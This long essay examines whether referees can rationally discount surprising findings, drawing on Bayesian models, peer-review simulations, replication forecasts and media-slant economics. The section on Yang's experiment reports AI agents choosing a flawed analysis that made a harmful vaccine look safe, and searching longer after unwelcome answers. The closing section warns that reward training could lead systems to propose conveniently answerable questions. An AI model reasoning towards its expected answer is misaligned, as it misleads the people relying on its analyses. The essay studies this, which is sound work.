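The gambler could have predicted the change before the wheel stopped. On the standard Bayesian account, a rational person can't expect new evidence to move their belief in a particular direction on average, because anyone who expects to become more confident already has a reason to be more confident. A referee with a 5% prior can expect a 14% chance that the evidence will raise it to 32% and an 86% chance that the evidence will lower it to 0.6%, which averages out at 5%.

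An experimenter who uses this as a test has to weight the results by how likely the referee thought they were. If half the manuscripts support the hypothesis when the referee expected 14% to, a perfectly rational referee will move towards the hypothesis on average.

Dorst argues that the standard account is too strict. People can often predict how reading a persuasive book or moving to a new city will change their opinions, and Dorst thinks such predictable changes can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning it is reasonable to be unsure how to respond to it.

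His main example is a word puzzle. Haley sees some letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, and has seven seconds to decide whether they can make a word. A fair coin has determined whether they can, with heads meaning that there is a word. If she finds "planet", she should be certain. If she finds nothing, she can't be sure what to think, because she may be missing something obvious. In Dorst's model there is no word half the time, and her belief that there is one should then fall to 1/3. A quarter of the time there is a word and she finds it. In the remaining quarter there is a word that she doesn't find, but the letters look promising and her belief should rise to 2/3. Her average belief afterwards is

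$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.58$$

She started at 0.5, so she can expect to become more confident, yet in every case she moves towards the truth. Dorst considers a long series of such puzzles in which she forgets the letters each time but keeps her opinion. Dorst proves that she can predict she will become almost certain that more than half the coins landed heads, though she starts out only 50% sure of it. She still expects each step on its own to make her more accurate about the coins.

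Looking for flaws in a study is a similar search. A referee who finds a flaw knows how to interpret it, but one who finds nothing is unsure whether the study is sound or the flaw was missed. Going further than Kelly's defence, Dorst's reasoning implies that referees who look for flaws only in contrary studies can expect to become surer of their old beliefs, and can be rational at every step even if they know they are being selective.

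*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that the ambiguity lies in Haley's prior beliefs, not in the evidence. Either she notices that the letters look promising or she doesn't. If she does, that is an observation like any other, and she should have estimated beforehand how often promising-looking letters go with a real word. With that estimate, her belief no longer drifts predictably. On this account, someone whose belief moves predictably has fallen short of rationality somewhere, which is understandable because nobody can keep track of so many probabilities.

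A comment below the post adds a betting argument. If Haley expects her belief in heads to rise to 52%, she should expect to be willing later to sell, for 48 cents, a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Someone who now buys a ticket from her that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents, and the right to the tails ticket for 48 cents, has paid 98 cents for a guaranteed dollar. Haley can refuse the second sale because she values the tails ticket at 50 cents today. But then she has to explain why she won't accept 49 cents now for a ticket she expects to value at 48 cents in a few seconds.

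Dorst replies to the standard account that people often can't tell exactly what their evidence supports, so a theory that assumes they can leaves out the most noticeable feature of the puzzle. Whichever side is right about rationality, an experiment could check one assumption of Dorst's model. In the model, Haley suspects more strongly that there is a word when she has missed one than when there was none to find. Likewise, referees who miss a planted flaw should trust the study less, on average, than referees who read the same study without the flaw. If they don't, Dorst's defence doesn't apply to them.

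Dorst also concedes that someone choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate if they did not scrutinise selectively. A journal is in a similar position because it sets rules for thousands of reviews, though a referee with one manuscript may not be. So even on Dorst's account, a journal has reason to require referees to check welcome and unwelcome results equally.

### Four AI agents with the same data

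These tests are hard to apply to people, who rarely record each step of their reasoning, but AI agents leave a log. Yang gave four agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) invented data to analyse and changed only what the data were said to be about.

In the medical task, 20,000 records showed whether people had been exposed to something and whether they later developed throat cancer. The exposure was described as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "exposure X". In the second task, agents had to judge whether manipulation of an election had exceeded half a percentage point. The election was described as Venezuelan, American or from an unnamed country. In the third, they had to judge whether an attack was more likely than not to succeed. The attack was described as Turkey attacking Cyprus, China attacking Taiwan or one unnamed state attacking another. The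 true answer was yes in all three tasks. Each task had ten datasets, and each agent made five attempts at each dataset under each description, for a total of 1,800 runs.

Yang first measured the agents' beliefs by asking each agent 162 times per subject which of two claims was more likely. All four agents ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of cancer and vaccination as the least likely. They also ranked manipulation as more likely in the Venezuelan election than in the American one, and Turkey as more likely to succeed than China.

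In all three subjects, the agents answered yes most often for the claim they had found most likely. In the medical task, Claude answered yes 84 percentage points more often for alcohol than for vaccination. The difference was 70 points for Gemini and 88 for GLM. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same yes-or-no answers whatever the description in the medical and military tasks, but the description did affect its answers about the election.

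Bayesian reasoning could explain all of the results so far. Yang's measure of belief also can't show whether the gaps were too large, because an agent that always picks alcohol over vaccination may think alcohol is slightly more likely or much more likely. The evidence of motivated reasoning comes from the logs.

The medical data included the number of doctor's visits and medicines *after* the exposure. Adjusting for these is a mistake that can hide real harm, since people made ill by the exposure may see a doctor more often. Yang also made a second version of the data, with another 600 runs, in which the exposure was harmless but the same adjustment made it look harmful. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent chose the mistaken analysis as its final answer.

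| Agent | Harmful exposure, called alcohol | Harmful exposure, called vaccination | Harmless exposure, called alcohol | Harmless exposure, called vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If an agent had an honest reason to treat doctor's visits differently for vaccines and alcohol, it should have done so in both versions of the data. But Claude and GLM usually adjusted for the visits when this made a harmful vaccine look safer, and never did when it would have made a harmless one look dangerous.

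The agents also tended to search longer after an unwelcome answer. When the exposure was harmful, all four ran more commands after first reaching the correct analysis for a vaccine than for alcohol. Claude averaged 4.5 further commands for vaccination and 1.1 for alcohol. When the exposure was harmless, three of the four ran more for alcohol, though Claude ran only slightly more (1.7 against 1.5).

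Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, and finds it weaker in the other two subjects. The agents could have seen which analysis was wrong without looking at its result, because the data description showed that the visits and medicines came from the follow-up period. If the fault had been hidden, the agents could fairly be defended on the grounds that an implausible answer is a reason to doubt the analysis that produced it, just as a contrary result is a reason to doubt a study.

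Yang then gave GLM less discretion. In the original task, GLM found the vaccine harmful in 12% of runs. This rose to 28% when the instructions said that the question was about the exposure's total effect, and to 46% when they also said that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. The figure for alcohol stayed at 100%, so the gap shrank from 88 points to 54. Another possible remedy is a fixed rule for choosing an analysis, which GPT-5.6 Sol's logs show it often applied regardless of the intermediate results.

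### The verdict on Mahoney and Koehler

Mahoney didn't ask his referees for their priors, so nobody can calculate how much discounting was justified. We can still make a rough check by treating a mark of 6 for method as certainty that the study was reliable and a mark of 0 as certainty that it wasn't. The referees who saw no results then gave it a 57% chance of being reliable, those with contrary results 40%, and those with supportive results 70%. If unreliable studies are equally likely to support either hypothesis, a rational referee who gave the contrary hypothesis a chance of between 11% and 25% would produce marks like these. Committed behaviourists could easily have held such a prior. The gap in the marks for method could therefore be rational, as long as the referees took "methodology" to include how well the researchers had carried out the study. If they were rating only the design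 described in the paper, the results shouldn't have affected their marks.

The Bayesian defence doesn't justify the gap in marks for data presentation, which was nearly as wide. Referees could see everything they needed to judge the presentation, and a hidden error in the experiment wouldn't make it worse. Mahoney's halo effect may explain the gap, but marking down a paper's presentation because of a general dislike of the paper is a bias. The typing mistake might have shown whether referees looked harder at contrary results, but the numbers were too small and inconsistent to settle it.

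Koehler's findings fit the defence better. In the reliability model, the gap between ratings grows as the prior moves away from one half, and his students with stronger beliefs did show a larger agreement effect. Jern and colleagues cite Koehler in support of the view that judging evidence this way can be rational.

MacCoun found it intriguing that the effect was stronger among sceptics, but they may have been no more biased than the parapsychologists, only surer of their view. Suppose both camps think 80% of telepathy experiments are reliable and that worthless ones succeed half the time. A sceptic who considers telepathy practically impossible should rate a failed experiment's probability of being reliable about 89 percentage points higher than a successful one's. A parapsychologist who is 90% sure of telepathy should favour the successful experiment by only about 43 points.

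The sceptics' written comments are also consistent with an honest discount. A referee who suspects an error that the manuscript doesn't reveal may well give a good report a low mark without detailed reasons. But that suspicion wouldn't excuse any agreement effect on Koehler's specific questions, such as whether the researchers had randomised the targets properly. No belief about telepathy could justify accepting a method of randomising in a failed experiment and objecting to the same method in a successful one.

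## When discounting keeps a false belief alive

Even if every referee discounts honestly, the field may fail to learn. Suppose referees give the hypothesis a 5% chance of being true, and several laboratories independently report support for it. As in the earlier example, 80% of studies are reliable and the unreliable ones give a "yes" half the time, so each "yes" should multiply the odds by 9. The table compares a sound reader with a double counter, who uses each surprising result twice.

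| Contrary studies read | Belief with sound updating | Belief with double counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 9% |
| 2 | 81% | 18% |
| 3 | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 88% |

If the contrary studies keep coming, the double counter eventually accepts the hypothesis, about two studies later than a sound reader. Real evidence is seldom so one-sided. Even if the hypothesis is true, one study in ten in this example will find against it, and a double counter gives that welcome result far more weight than an unwelcome one. Someone who starts out 1% confident in the hypothesis, double-counts nine contrary studies and then reads one welcome study ends up about 3% confident. If the welcome study comes first, they end up below 0.1%. A sound reader of the same ten studies would be practically certain that the hypothesis is true, whatever the order.

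### A journal that rejects unreliable studies

Now suppose that nobody double-counts, but a journal rejects any study that the referee thinks is less than 50% likely to be reliable. The referee correctly works out that the first contrary study has a 29% chance of being reliable, so the journal rejects it and nobody else reads it. The next referee therefore starts at 5% again, reaches 29% again and rejects the second study. If this keeps happening, a hundred laboratories could find the same thing without changing anyone's mind.

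If the journal had published the first study, the second referee would have started at 32% and given the second study a 72% chance of being reliable. The second study would also have raised the first one's chance from 29% to 72%, because two independent studies that agree make each other more credible. The journal loses this benefit by judging each study in isolation.

Whether the journal ever accepts a contrary study depends on the prior. The reliability formula gives a figure of at least one half only when

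$$h \ge \frac{(1-r)\,a}{r}$$

which is 12.5% with these numbers. A field that gives the hypothesis a 15% chance will publish the first contrary study and soon change its mind. A field that gives it 10% will never publish one.

If the hypothesis is true, 100 studies of it will on average include 80 reliable ones that support it, 10 unreliable ones that support it and 10 unreliable ones that contradict it. The journal rejects the first 90 and publishes the last 10, so every study it publishes on the question is unreliable. Each one's referee had given it an 88% chance of being reliable. Readers who take the first published study at face value will lower their belief in the hypothesis from 5% to 0.6%, which makes studies that support it even less likely to be published.

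Readers could work out whether the hypothesis is true from a count of rejections, without seeing the papers, because the journal would reject about 90% of these studies if it were true and about 10% if it were false. But journals don't usually publish such counts.

Disagreement among referees can also break the deadlock. A referee who gives the hypothesis a 20% chance would rate a contrary study 62% likely to be right and accept it. If one referee in ten is like this, and each study goes to a single referee, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten contrary studies will be published. Other referees who read it will then give the hypothesis a 32% chance and accept the next contrary study. Esarey (2017) simulated several systems of peer review and found that chance strongly affects acceptance under all of them, because referees and readers have different standards. This is usually a defect,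 and in the simulations an average reader would have judged most accepted papers to be below the journal's standards. But if a journal's referees all shared the same low prior, their decisions would be more consistent and they would never find out that they were wrong.

### Learning whom to trust

Referees often see several papers from the same laboratory and form an opinion about whether to trust it. If they do this by expectation-based updating, a laboratory that keeps reporting results that contradict their beliefs will lose their trust even if it is right. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to compare ways of judging a source whose quality is unknown.

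In the version that Merdes and colleagues later repeated and extended, an agent receives ten reports from one source, each saying that a claim is true or that it is false. The agent starts out undecided about the claim and expects the source to be right two times in three. One kind of agent never changes that estimate, another uses expectation-based updating, and a third instead knows exactly how often the source is right. Someone using outcome-based updating would come close to that knowledge after checking enough of the source's past claims. The sources range from always wrong to always right, and each combination of settings has 1,000 runs.

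The researchers scored the agents' final beliefs with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability an agent gives a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A lower score is better. An agent that is 80% sure of a claim scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false.

On average, agents that used expectation-based updating were about as accurate as agents that never revised their trust in the source, and slightly less accurate when the source was usually right. Both kinds of agent did badly when the source was usually wrong, although one version of the updating agent could in principle have recognised such a source.

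For example, suppose that agent receives two reports of the same falsehood from a source that always lies. The first raises the agent's belief in the falsehood from 50% to 67%. The second now fits what the agent believes, so the agent takes it as evidence that the source is reliable. After both reports, the agent is 80% sure of the falsehood, and its trust in the source has risen from 67% to 70%.

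Background knowledge of how often claims of this kind are true made the version that could recognise a misleading source noticeably more accurate with sources that were usually wrong. But when such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the updating agents relied so heavily on their expectations that they virtually ignored the data. With good sources, this could leave them less accurate than agents with fixed trust. Merdes (2018) concludes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* that updating trust in this way fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if the background knowledge is accurate enough. A referee whose beliefs about the field are right can therefore learn which laboratories are good from whether their results fit those beliefs. If the beliefs are wrong, the referee will learn to distrust the good laboratories.

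The results are more complicated when agents talk to one another. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) simulated networks of 50 agents over 50 steps. The claim was always true. At each step an agent might receive evidence, and agents that were confident enough might tell their neighbours what they believed. The researchers compared agents that updated their trust with agents that didn't, and gave the same evidence to agents that couldn't communicate.

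When sources were right 66% of the time, the communicating agents that updated their trust were ahead after 20 steps, but the communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the trust-updating networks had split into camps, because agents that had come to see a source as usually wrong treated its reports as evidence for the opposite. The researchers expect that isolated agents with fixed trust, the slowest of all, would eventually overtake all the others, but they didn't run the simulation long enough to check. When sources were very reliable, no camps formed and agents that updated their trust reached the truth sooner.

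The researchers did not fully agree about what to make of this. Reaching the right answer quickly is valuable if the question is whether there is a tiger in the forest. Most scientific questions are less urgent, and it matters more that a community can still recover from a bad start.

### Communities that share their data

The agents in those networks told each other only their opinions. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) found that a community can also split when its members share all their evidence. In their model, scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that the old treatment works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever treatment seems better and shares the results with everyone. Only those who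 use the new treatment produce information about it.

Scientists trust a colleague's evidence less if the colleague's beliefs are further from their own. The probability they give to reported evidence $E$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(E) = 1 - \min(1,\, md)\,\bigl[1 - P(E)\bigr]$$

where $P(E)$ is how likely they thought that evidence was before they heard the report, $d$ is the difference between the two scientists' beliefs, and $m$ sets how fast trust falls as that difference grows. If the two agree exactly, the listener accepts the evidence as certain. Once $md$ reaches 1, the listener gives the evidence the same probability as if the colleague had said nothing, so the report has no effect.

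This produces a feedback loop. Suppose one scientist gives the new treatment a 60% chance of being better and another gives it 30%. The first tests it and gets a good result, which might raise the first scientist's belief to 88% but the second's only to 45%, because the second partly distrusts the first. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second scientist will discount the next good result more heavily.

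Without any discounting, the simulated communities always reached a consensus, usually the right one. With it, across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of communities agreed on the truth, 10% agreed on the wrong answer, and 50% split permanently. They warn against taking the exact percentages seriously, since these depend on the settings they chose. More importantly, permanent splits appeared only when some scientists gave others' evidence no weight at all, or treated it as evidence for the opposite. When $m$ was 1, so that scientists always gave a colleague's evidence at least a little weight, every community still reached a consensus, but took two or three times as long on average.

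O'Connor and Weatherall compare the model with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Most physicians think a short course of antibiotics cures Lyme disease, and that any lasting symptoms come from earlier damage or other illnesses. They point to randomised trials in which longer treatment brought no benefit. A minority think the infection itself can persist, and cite studies of macaques that still tested positive after intensive treatment. Both groups want to help the same patients and can read the same papers, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think the majority are influenced by industry.

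The scientists in this model discount a study because of who did it, whereas a referee discounts a contrary study because of what it found. The journal that rejects contrary studies still has much the same effect as complete discounting. Its referees give those studies some weight, since each referee moves from 5% to 32%, but rejection keeps the studies from changing anyone else's belief.

### When stubbornness helps

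Some models suggest that a community can benefit from members who are slow to change their minds. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, a first trial on ten patients has a 26% chance of producing four or fewer successes, which would make the treatment look worse than the old one. If everyone fully accepts such a result, they may all stop using the new treatment, and nobody will discover the mistake. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning*, found that a moderate level of confirmation bias improves learning in groups like these because it makes them learn more slowly.

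*Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making* describes a different model with a similar result. Its simulated agents watch each other's choices and rewards, and learn more from what confirms their views than from what contradicts them. This bias helped groups in a wide range of conditions. But when the bias exceeded a critical strength, groups with plentiful rewards could settle into either of two patterns, one clearly worse than the other, and small groups also polarized.

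These results defend stubborn researchers better than they defend stubborn referees. A researcher who refuses to give up on an unpopular treatment keeps collecting evidence that everyone else can use. A referee who refuses to believe in the treatment and rejects that evidence only keeps others from seeing it. The models support staying sceptical as a referee but still recommending publication.

Park, Peacey and Munafò (2013), in *Modelling the effects of subjective and objective decision making*, make a stronger case for letting referees use their opinions. They worried about herding, where scientists follow the published literature instead of their own evidence. Suppose each scientist runs an experiment that is right 60% of the time, and the first two scientists both publish papers supporting hypothesis A. A third scientist's experiment supports B. Two experiments against one still favour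 A, so the third scientist reasonably writes a paper supporting A, and so does everybody afterwards. The first two experiments have a 16% chance of both being wrong, in which case the later papers will never correct them.

In the model of Park and colleagues, a scientist submits a paper supporting one of two hypotheses, and a second scientist reviews it. The second then submits a paper for a third to review, and so on. According to *Scientists falter as much as bankers in pursuit of answers* (Rathi, 2013), they compared three conditions: referees could use their own unpublished results to judge the paper, referees had to be as objective as possible, or the journal published everything without review. Herding occurred in all three, but when referees could use their own results, it took longest to set in and the community's beliefs were closest to the truth.

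According to Chemistry World's *Behaviour model hints at how peer review can stop scientists adopting the wrong hypotheses*, the chance of publishing a wrong conclusion fell at first under objective review and then levelled off, but it kept falling under moderately subjective review. In *Can peer review be improved?*, Peacey (2014) explains that only a subjective verdict gives other scientists information about the referee's own evidence.

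This seems to contradict the example of the rejecting journal, where referees' opinions kept the field in error, but two differences between the models explain it. First, Park's referees have unpublished evidence of their own, whereas the rejecting journal's referees all took their 5% from the same literature, so their verdicts add nothing to it. Second, everyone in Park's model hears about rejections, which journals in reality keep private. The research-fraud specialist Daniele Fanelli criticised the model's assumption in Nature's *Peer reviewers urged to speak their minds* (2013). If everyone knows that the third scientist rejected the second paper supporting A, the community has learned about the experiment that supported B, whereas a rejection nobody hears of only loses the community a paper.

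Fanelli also objected that each paper in the model has only one referee and each scientist publishes only once. The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that the model was relevant, because science doesn't progress paper by paper in a series of opposing hypotheses. Munafò's practical suggestion, to ask referees directly how strongly they believe a paper's results, survives these objections fairly well. If an editor published the answers alongside the paper, readers would get the referee's information without losing the author's.

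### How well experts predict which findings will hold up

A referee's opinion is worth passing on only if it contains information. The best evidence on whether it does comes from projects that ask experts to predict whether a finding will replicate, meaning that a new study using similar methods will get a similar result. Replications fail often enough that experts can't score well by always predicting success. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers and found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 (55%).

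In a companion project, two teams collected forecasts of whether 3,000 papers would replicate. One team ran surveys and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price serves as a probability. The other had small groups discuss each paper before giving estimates. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked the forecasts against 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of the studies correctly and the discussion groups 68%. For both teams, there was a 76% chance that a study that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't.

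That is clearly better than guessing, but it isn't strong evidence about any one study. If a forecaster is right 73% of the time about both successes and failures, a prediction of failure has a Bayes factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, against the finding. It would lower the probability that the finding is true from 50% to 27%. By comparison, a single study in the worked example has a Bayes factor of 9. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, similarly conclude that running a replication is much more informative than asking for predictions.

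Their forecasters were also too optimistic about 28 classic experiments in psychology and decision-making. Forecasters in the markets expected 70% to replicate and those in the survey expected 65%, but 57% did. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.43 for the markets and 0.26 for the survey, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. So experts tend to believe published findings too readily, which gives some support for discounting all findings, including welcome ones.

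Experts may add little to what anyone could calculate from the paper. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares prediction markets with a simple statistical measure on 70 studies. The markets had a Brier score of 0.220 and the statistical measure 0.216. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time would score 0.25. The traders could have used their knowledge of the subject, the authors and earlier replications, which the statistical measure doesn't use. That knowledge may still have been useful, because combining the two forecasts might give better predictions than either alone.

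Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested such a combination by training software agents on 402 earlier replications and letting them trade alongside people on 30 new ones, five from each of six fields. The mixed markets did as well as or better than markets of software agents alone, except in marketing and education. Human judgment seems to contribute something, but five studies per field are too few to tell in which fields it helps.

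It is unclear how much experience matters. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports forecasts of whether 100 claims from early papers on the pandemic would replicate. Experienced forecasters were not significantly more accurate than beginners, and the two groups' judgments correlated at only 0.48.

Agreement among experts is separate from their accuracy, and it affects how much a paper's chances depend on which referee it gets. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, asked six psychologists what a small-to-medium effect looks like in their field. The psychologists placed virtual chips on a grid to show how likely they thought each effect size was. The size they rated most likely ranged from 0.1 standard deviations for one social psychologist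 to 0.6 for a neuroscientist.

Stefan and colleagues then used each expert's answers to recalculate 1,710 published tests. For most pairs of experts, the Bayes factors favoured the same side in more than 90% of tests, and the lowest figure for any pair was 77.5%. Experts agreed less about whether the evidence was strong (a Bayes factor of at least 10 in either direction), and for one pair agreement fell to 47%. But no test gave one expert strong evidence for an effect and another strong evidence against it.

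This is reassuring about the assumption of how large an effect would be if it existed, which caused so much trouble in the dispute over Bem's experiments. It doesn't show whether experts agree on the prior probability that the effect is real, because the psychologists had to assume that it was real and in the expected direction. A referee judging a contrary result has to make unbiased predictions about a scenario that contradicts the referee's convictions. It is unclear whether experts can do this, which is partly why Stefan and colleagues had the psychologists assume the effect.

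### What the forecasts do not test

Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results from published papers, so their sample excluded manuscripts that referees had rejected as implausible. We therefore can't infer from a forecaster's record on published findings how many of the rejected findings were true.

Few of the published findings would have overturned a field's consensus, so a forecaster can have a good record without ever recognising one that would. If one of the 37 studies had been a true finding that everyone in the field disbelieved, getting it wrong would have lowered a forecaster's accuracy by less than three percentage points, even though it might have been the most important paper of the 37 for the field. A forecaster who dismissed every surprising claim would usually be right, but would be wrong whenever such a claim was true, which is when a field most needs its referees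 to be open-minded.

An expert who correctly predicts that a result will replicate may still be wrong about what it means, because the replication can have the same flaws as the original experiment.

The forecasters also worked under different conditions from referees. They knew that somebody would check at least some of their answers, and the traders stood to gain by being right. The teams combined many people's judgments, which cancels out some individual errors. A referee works alone, and if a journal rejects the study, usually nobody finds out whether the referee was right.

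These gaps matter because the worked example is sensitive to small differences in the prior. The journal's referees never learn if they start at 5%, but they learn quickly if they start at 15%. Among 20 contrary claims, a 5% success rate would produce one true finding on average and a 15% rate would produce three, so a sample that small could easily fail to distinguish the two rates. To find out whether referees' priors on contrary results are roughly accurate, someone would have to record those priors in advance and then replicate a large sample of contrary studies, including those that journals rejected.

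## What authors and AI systems learn when agreement is rewarded

In the examples so far, laboratories have reported whatever they found. That would be a safe assumption if referees' opinions didn't affect what laboratories report. A reader who privately discounts a surprising study doesn't change the study, and at worst ends up with a mistaken belief. But a referee's rating helps decide whether a paper is published, and authors know this when they choose which analysis to run and which results to submit. If the discount influences those choices, referees no longer see the mixture of studies that made the discount reasonable.

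### Newspapers that want to look accurate

The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) model this problem for the news media in *Media Bias and Reputation*. They assume that readers want only the truth and judge newspapers as a Bayesian should, and that newspapers want only to make money. Even under these assumptions, newspapers slant the news.

Suppose readers are 80% sure that a government scheme has failed. An excellent newspaper always finds out whether it has, and prints the answer. An ordinary newspaper has evidence that points the right way 90% of the time, and can print what it likes. Readers can't tell which kind they are reading, and a newspaper that seems excellent will make more money in future.

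If ordinary newspapers printed what their evidence showed, they would report failure 74% of the time, compared with 80% for excellent ones. Readers who thought a newspaper equally likely to be excellent or ordinary should then raise their probability that it is excellent to 52% after a report of failure, and lower it to 43% after a report of success. So an ordinary newspaper with evidence of success can improve its reputation by reporting failure.

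Readers will come to expect this, and the more often ordinary newspapers do it, the less a report of failure reveals about quality. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that the slanting settles at the level where both reports are equally good for a newspaper's reputation, which means that ordinary newspapers report failure exactly as often as excellent ones. Let $\theta$ be the readers' prior for the answer they expect and $\pi$ the accuracy of an ordinary newspaper's evidence. In the best case for readers, the share of contrary evidence that an ordinary newspaper misreports is

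$$\sigma = \frac{(2\theta - 1)(1-\pi)}{\theta(1-\pi) + (1-\theta)\pi}$$

With these numbers it is 23%. An ordinary newspaper is then right 88% of the time overall instead of 90%, but only 69% of the time when the scheme has worked, so readers lose the most accuracy when their own belief is wrong.

The newspapers gain nothing from slanting their reports. Readers allow for it, so after either report they still think the newspaper 50% likely to be excellent, and they will pay less for a less informative newspaper. If excellent newspapers are rare enough, a rule forcing ordinary newspapers to print what they found would make the ordinary ones better off and readers no worse off. No newspaper can achieve this on its own, because readers who trusted it to be honest would again take a report of failure as a sign of excellence.

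Slanting is riskier if readers may later learn the truth, since an error proves that a newspaper isn't excellent. If readers always learn the truth, ordinary newspapers print what they find. In this example, if a newspaper shares its readers' prior and values its reputation in proportion to their confidence in it, honesty is the better strategy once readers have about a 30% chance of learning the truth.

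Competition can also reduce slant. A rival that has checked the story protects its own reputation by printing the correct version, which exposes any slant in the first report, so the first newspaper slants less when it has more independent rivals. If one company owns all the newspapers and they share a reputation, the others always confirm the first report, and adding more newspapers makes no difference. A newspaper with equal numbers of readers on each side of a question also reports honestly, because a slant that impressed one half would put off the other. But readers may instead split into two groups, each with a newspaper that slants towards its views.

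Gentzkow and Shapiro offer some evidence that feedback matters. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain or snow, it comes about 20% of the time. New York Times sports editors, whose predictions readers could soon check, picked one local football team more often than average and the other less often, after allowing for the betting odds. That counts against the simpler theory that newspapers print whatever pleases their readers. However, two teams are a small sample, and weather forecasters may have other reasons to be honest.

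### What an author gains from the expected answer

Referees' ratings can affect authors in the same way. In the worked example, the referee gives a hypothesis a 5% chance of being true, and rates a study 88% likely to be reliable if it finds against the hypothesis and 29% if it finds in favour. An author whose first analysis supports the hypothesis may have a second, equally respectable analysis that doesn't. Reporting the second raises the rating by 59 percentage points, so a journal that rejects anything rated below 50% would publish the study instead of rejecting it.

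An author who also thought the hypothesis unlikely could sincerely believe that the first answer was a mistake and that the second corrected it. Two of the AI agents in Yang's experiment often chose analyses that fitted their beliefs, even though no referee was going to rate them.

If authors can't tell whether their own studies are reliable, they will replace sound contrary results as readily as unsound ones. The table shows how this affects the expected results, those that go against the hypothesis.

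| Contrary results that authors replace | Bayes factor of an expected result against the hypothesis | Belief in the hypothesis after an expected result | Share of all reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.6% | 90% |
| Half | 1.7 | 3.0% | 92.5% |
| Nine in ten | 1.1 | 4.6% | 94.5% |
| All | 1 | 5% | 95% |

In the last row every author reports the expected answer, so the referee learns nothing from reading a study. Yet 95% of the reports are correct, because the hypothesis is false 95% of the time, compared with 90% when everyone was honest. Checking afterwards whether authors were right would therefore not discourage them from reporting the expected answer. Gentzkow and Shapiro could rely on such checks because they assumed that an ordinary newspaper's evidence was more accurate than its readers' prior, whereas here a study's evidence is less accurate than the referee's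 prior.

The newspapers in their model also know which kind they are. If careless authors likewise know that their studies are unreliable, the referee's discount can become unjustified. Suppose that, of 1,000 studies, 40 reliable and 100 unreliable ones support the hypothesis. Careful authors report their results, but careless authors replace 90 of their supporting results with results against the hypothesis. The referee then sees 50 studies in favour, 40 of them reliable, and 950 against, 760 of them reliable. The proportion is 80% in both groups, just as a newspaper's reputation ends up the same after either report.

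The referee's 29% rating for studies that support the hypothesis was right when careless studies supported it half the time. They now support it only 5% of the time, because their authors learned from the ratings to avoid doing so. A referee who keeps using the old ratings gives 29% to the 40 careful and 10 careless studies that support the hypothesis, and 88% to the 190 careless studies that don't.

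Replications could check published results as rival newspapers check each other's reports in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, but the rivals in the model know the truth for certain. A laboratory that repeats a study has imperfect data and may face the same referees, so it has the same reason to report the expected answer. Gentzkow and Shapiro didn't apply their model to replication, but it suggests that replicators will keep authors honest only if the replicators aren't rewarded for agreement themselves.

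### Citations as a reward

An AI system that developers train on a community's verdicts is in much the same position as these authors. Training pushes it towards whatever scores well, even if it has no desire for a good reputation. Three studies from 2026 show how developers can turn such verdicts into a reward or an automatic judge. The studies are mainly about judging and proposing ideas, so the greater danger is that a system will learn to propose questions with convenient answers, rather than that it will pick a convenient analysis.

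Tong and colleagues formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A model read the two titles and abstracts, predicted which paper had more citations, and received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The best version was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It reached 83.1% on papers from after the training period, and 88.5% on pairs ranked by conference referees' scores instead of citations.

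They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model wrote several ideas for each starting paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. Three other AI models, voting by majority, preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's in 81.5% of cases. When a judge with no training on citations supplied the reward, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describes another generator that learned from a model's estimates of impact, and evaluators again preferred the ideas it produced after training.

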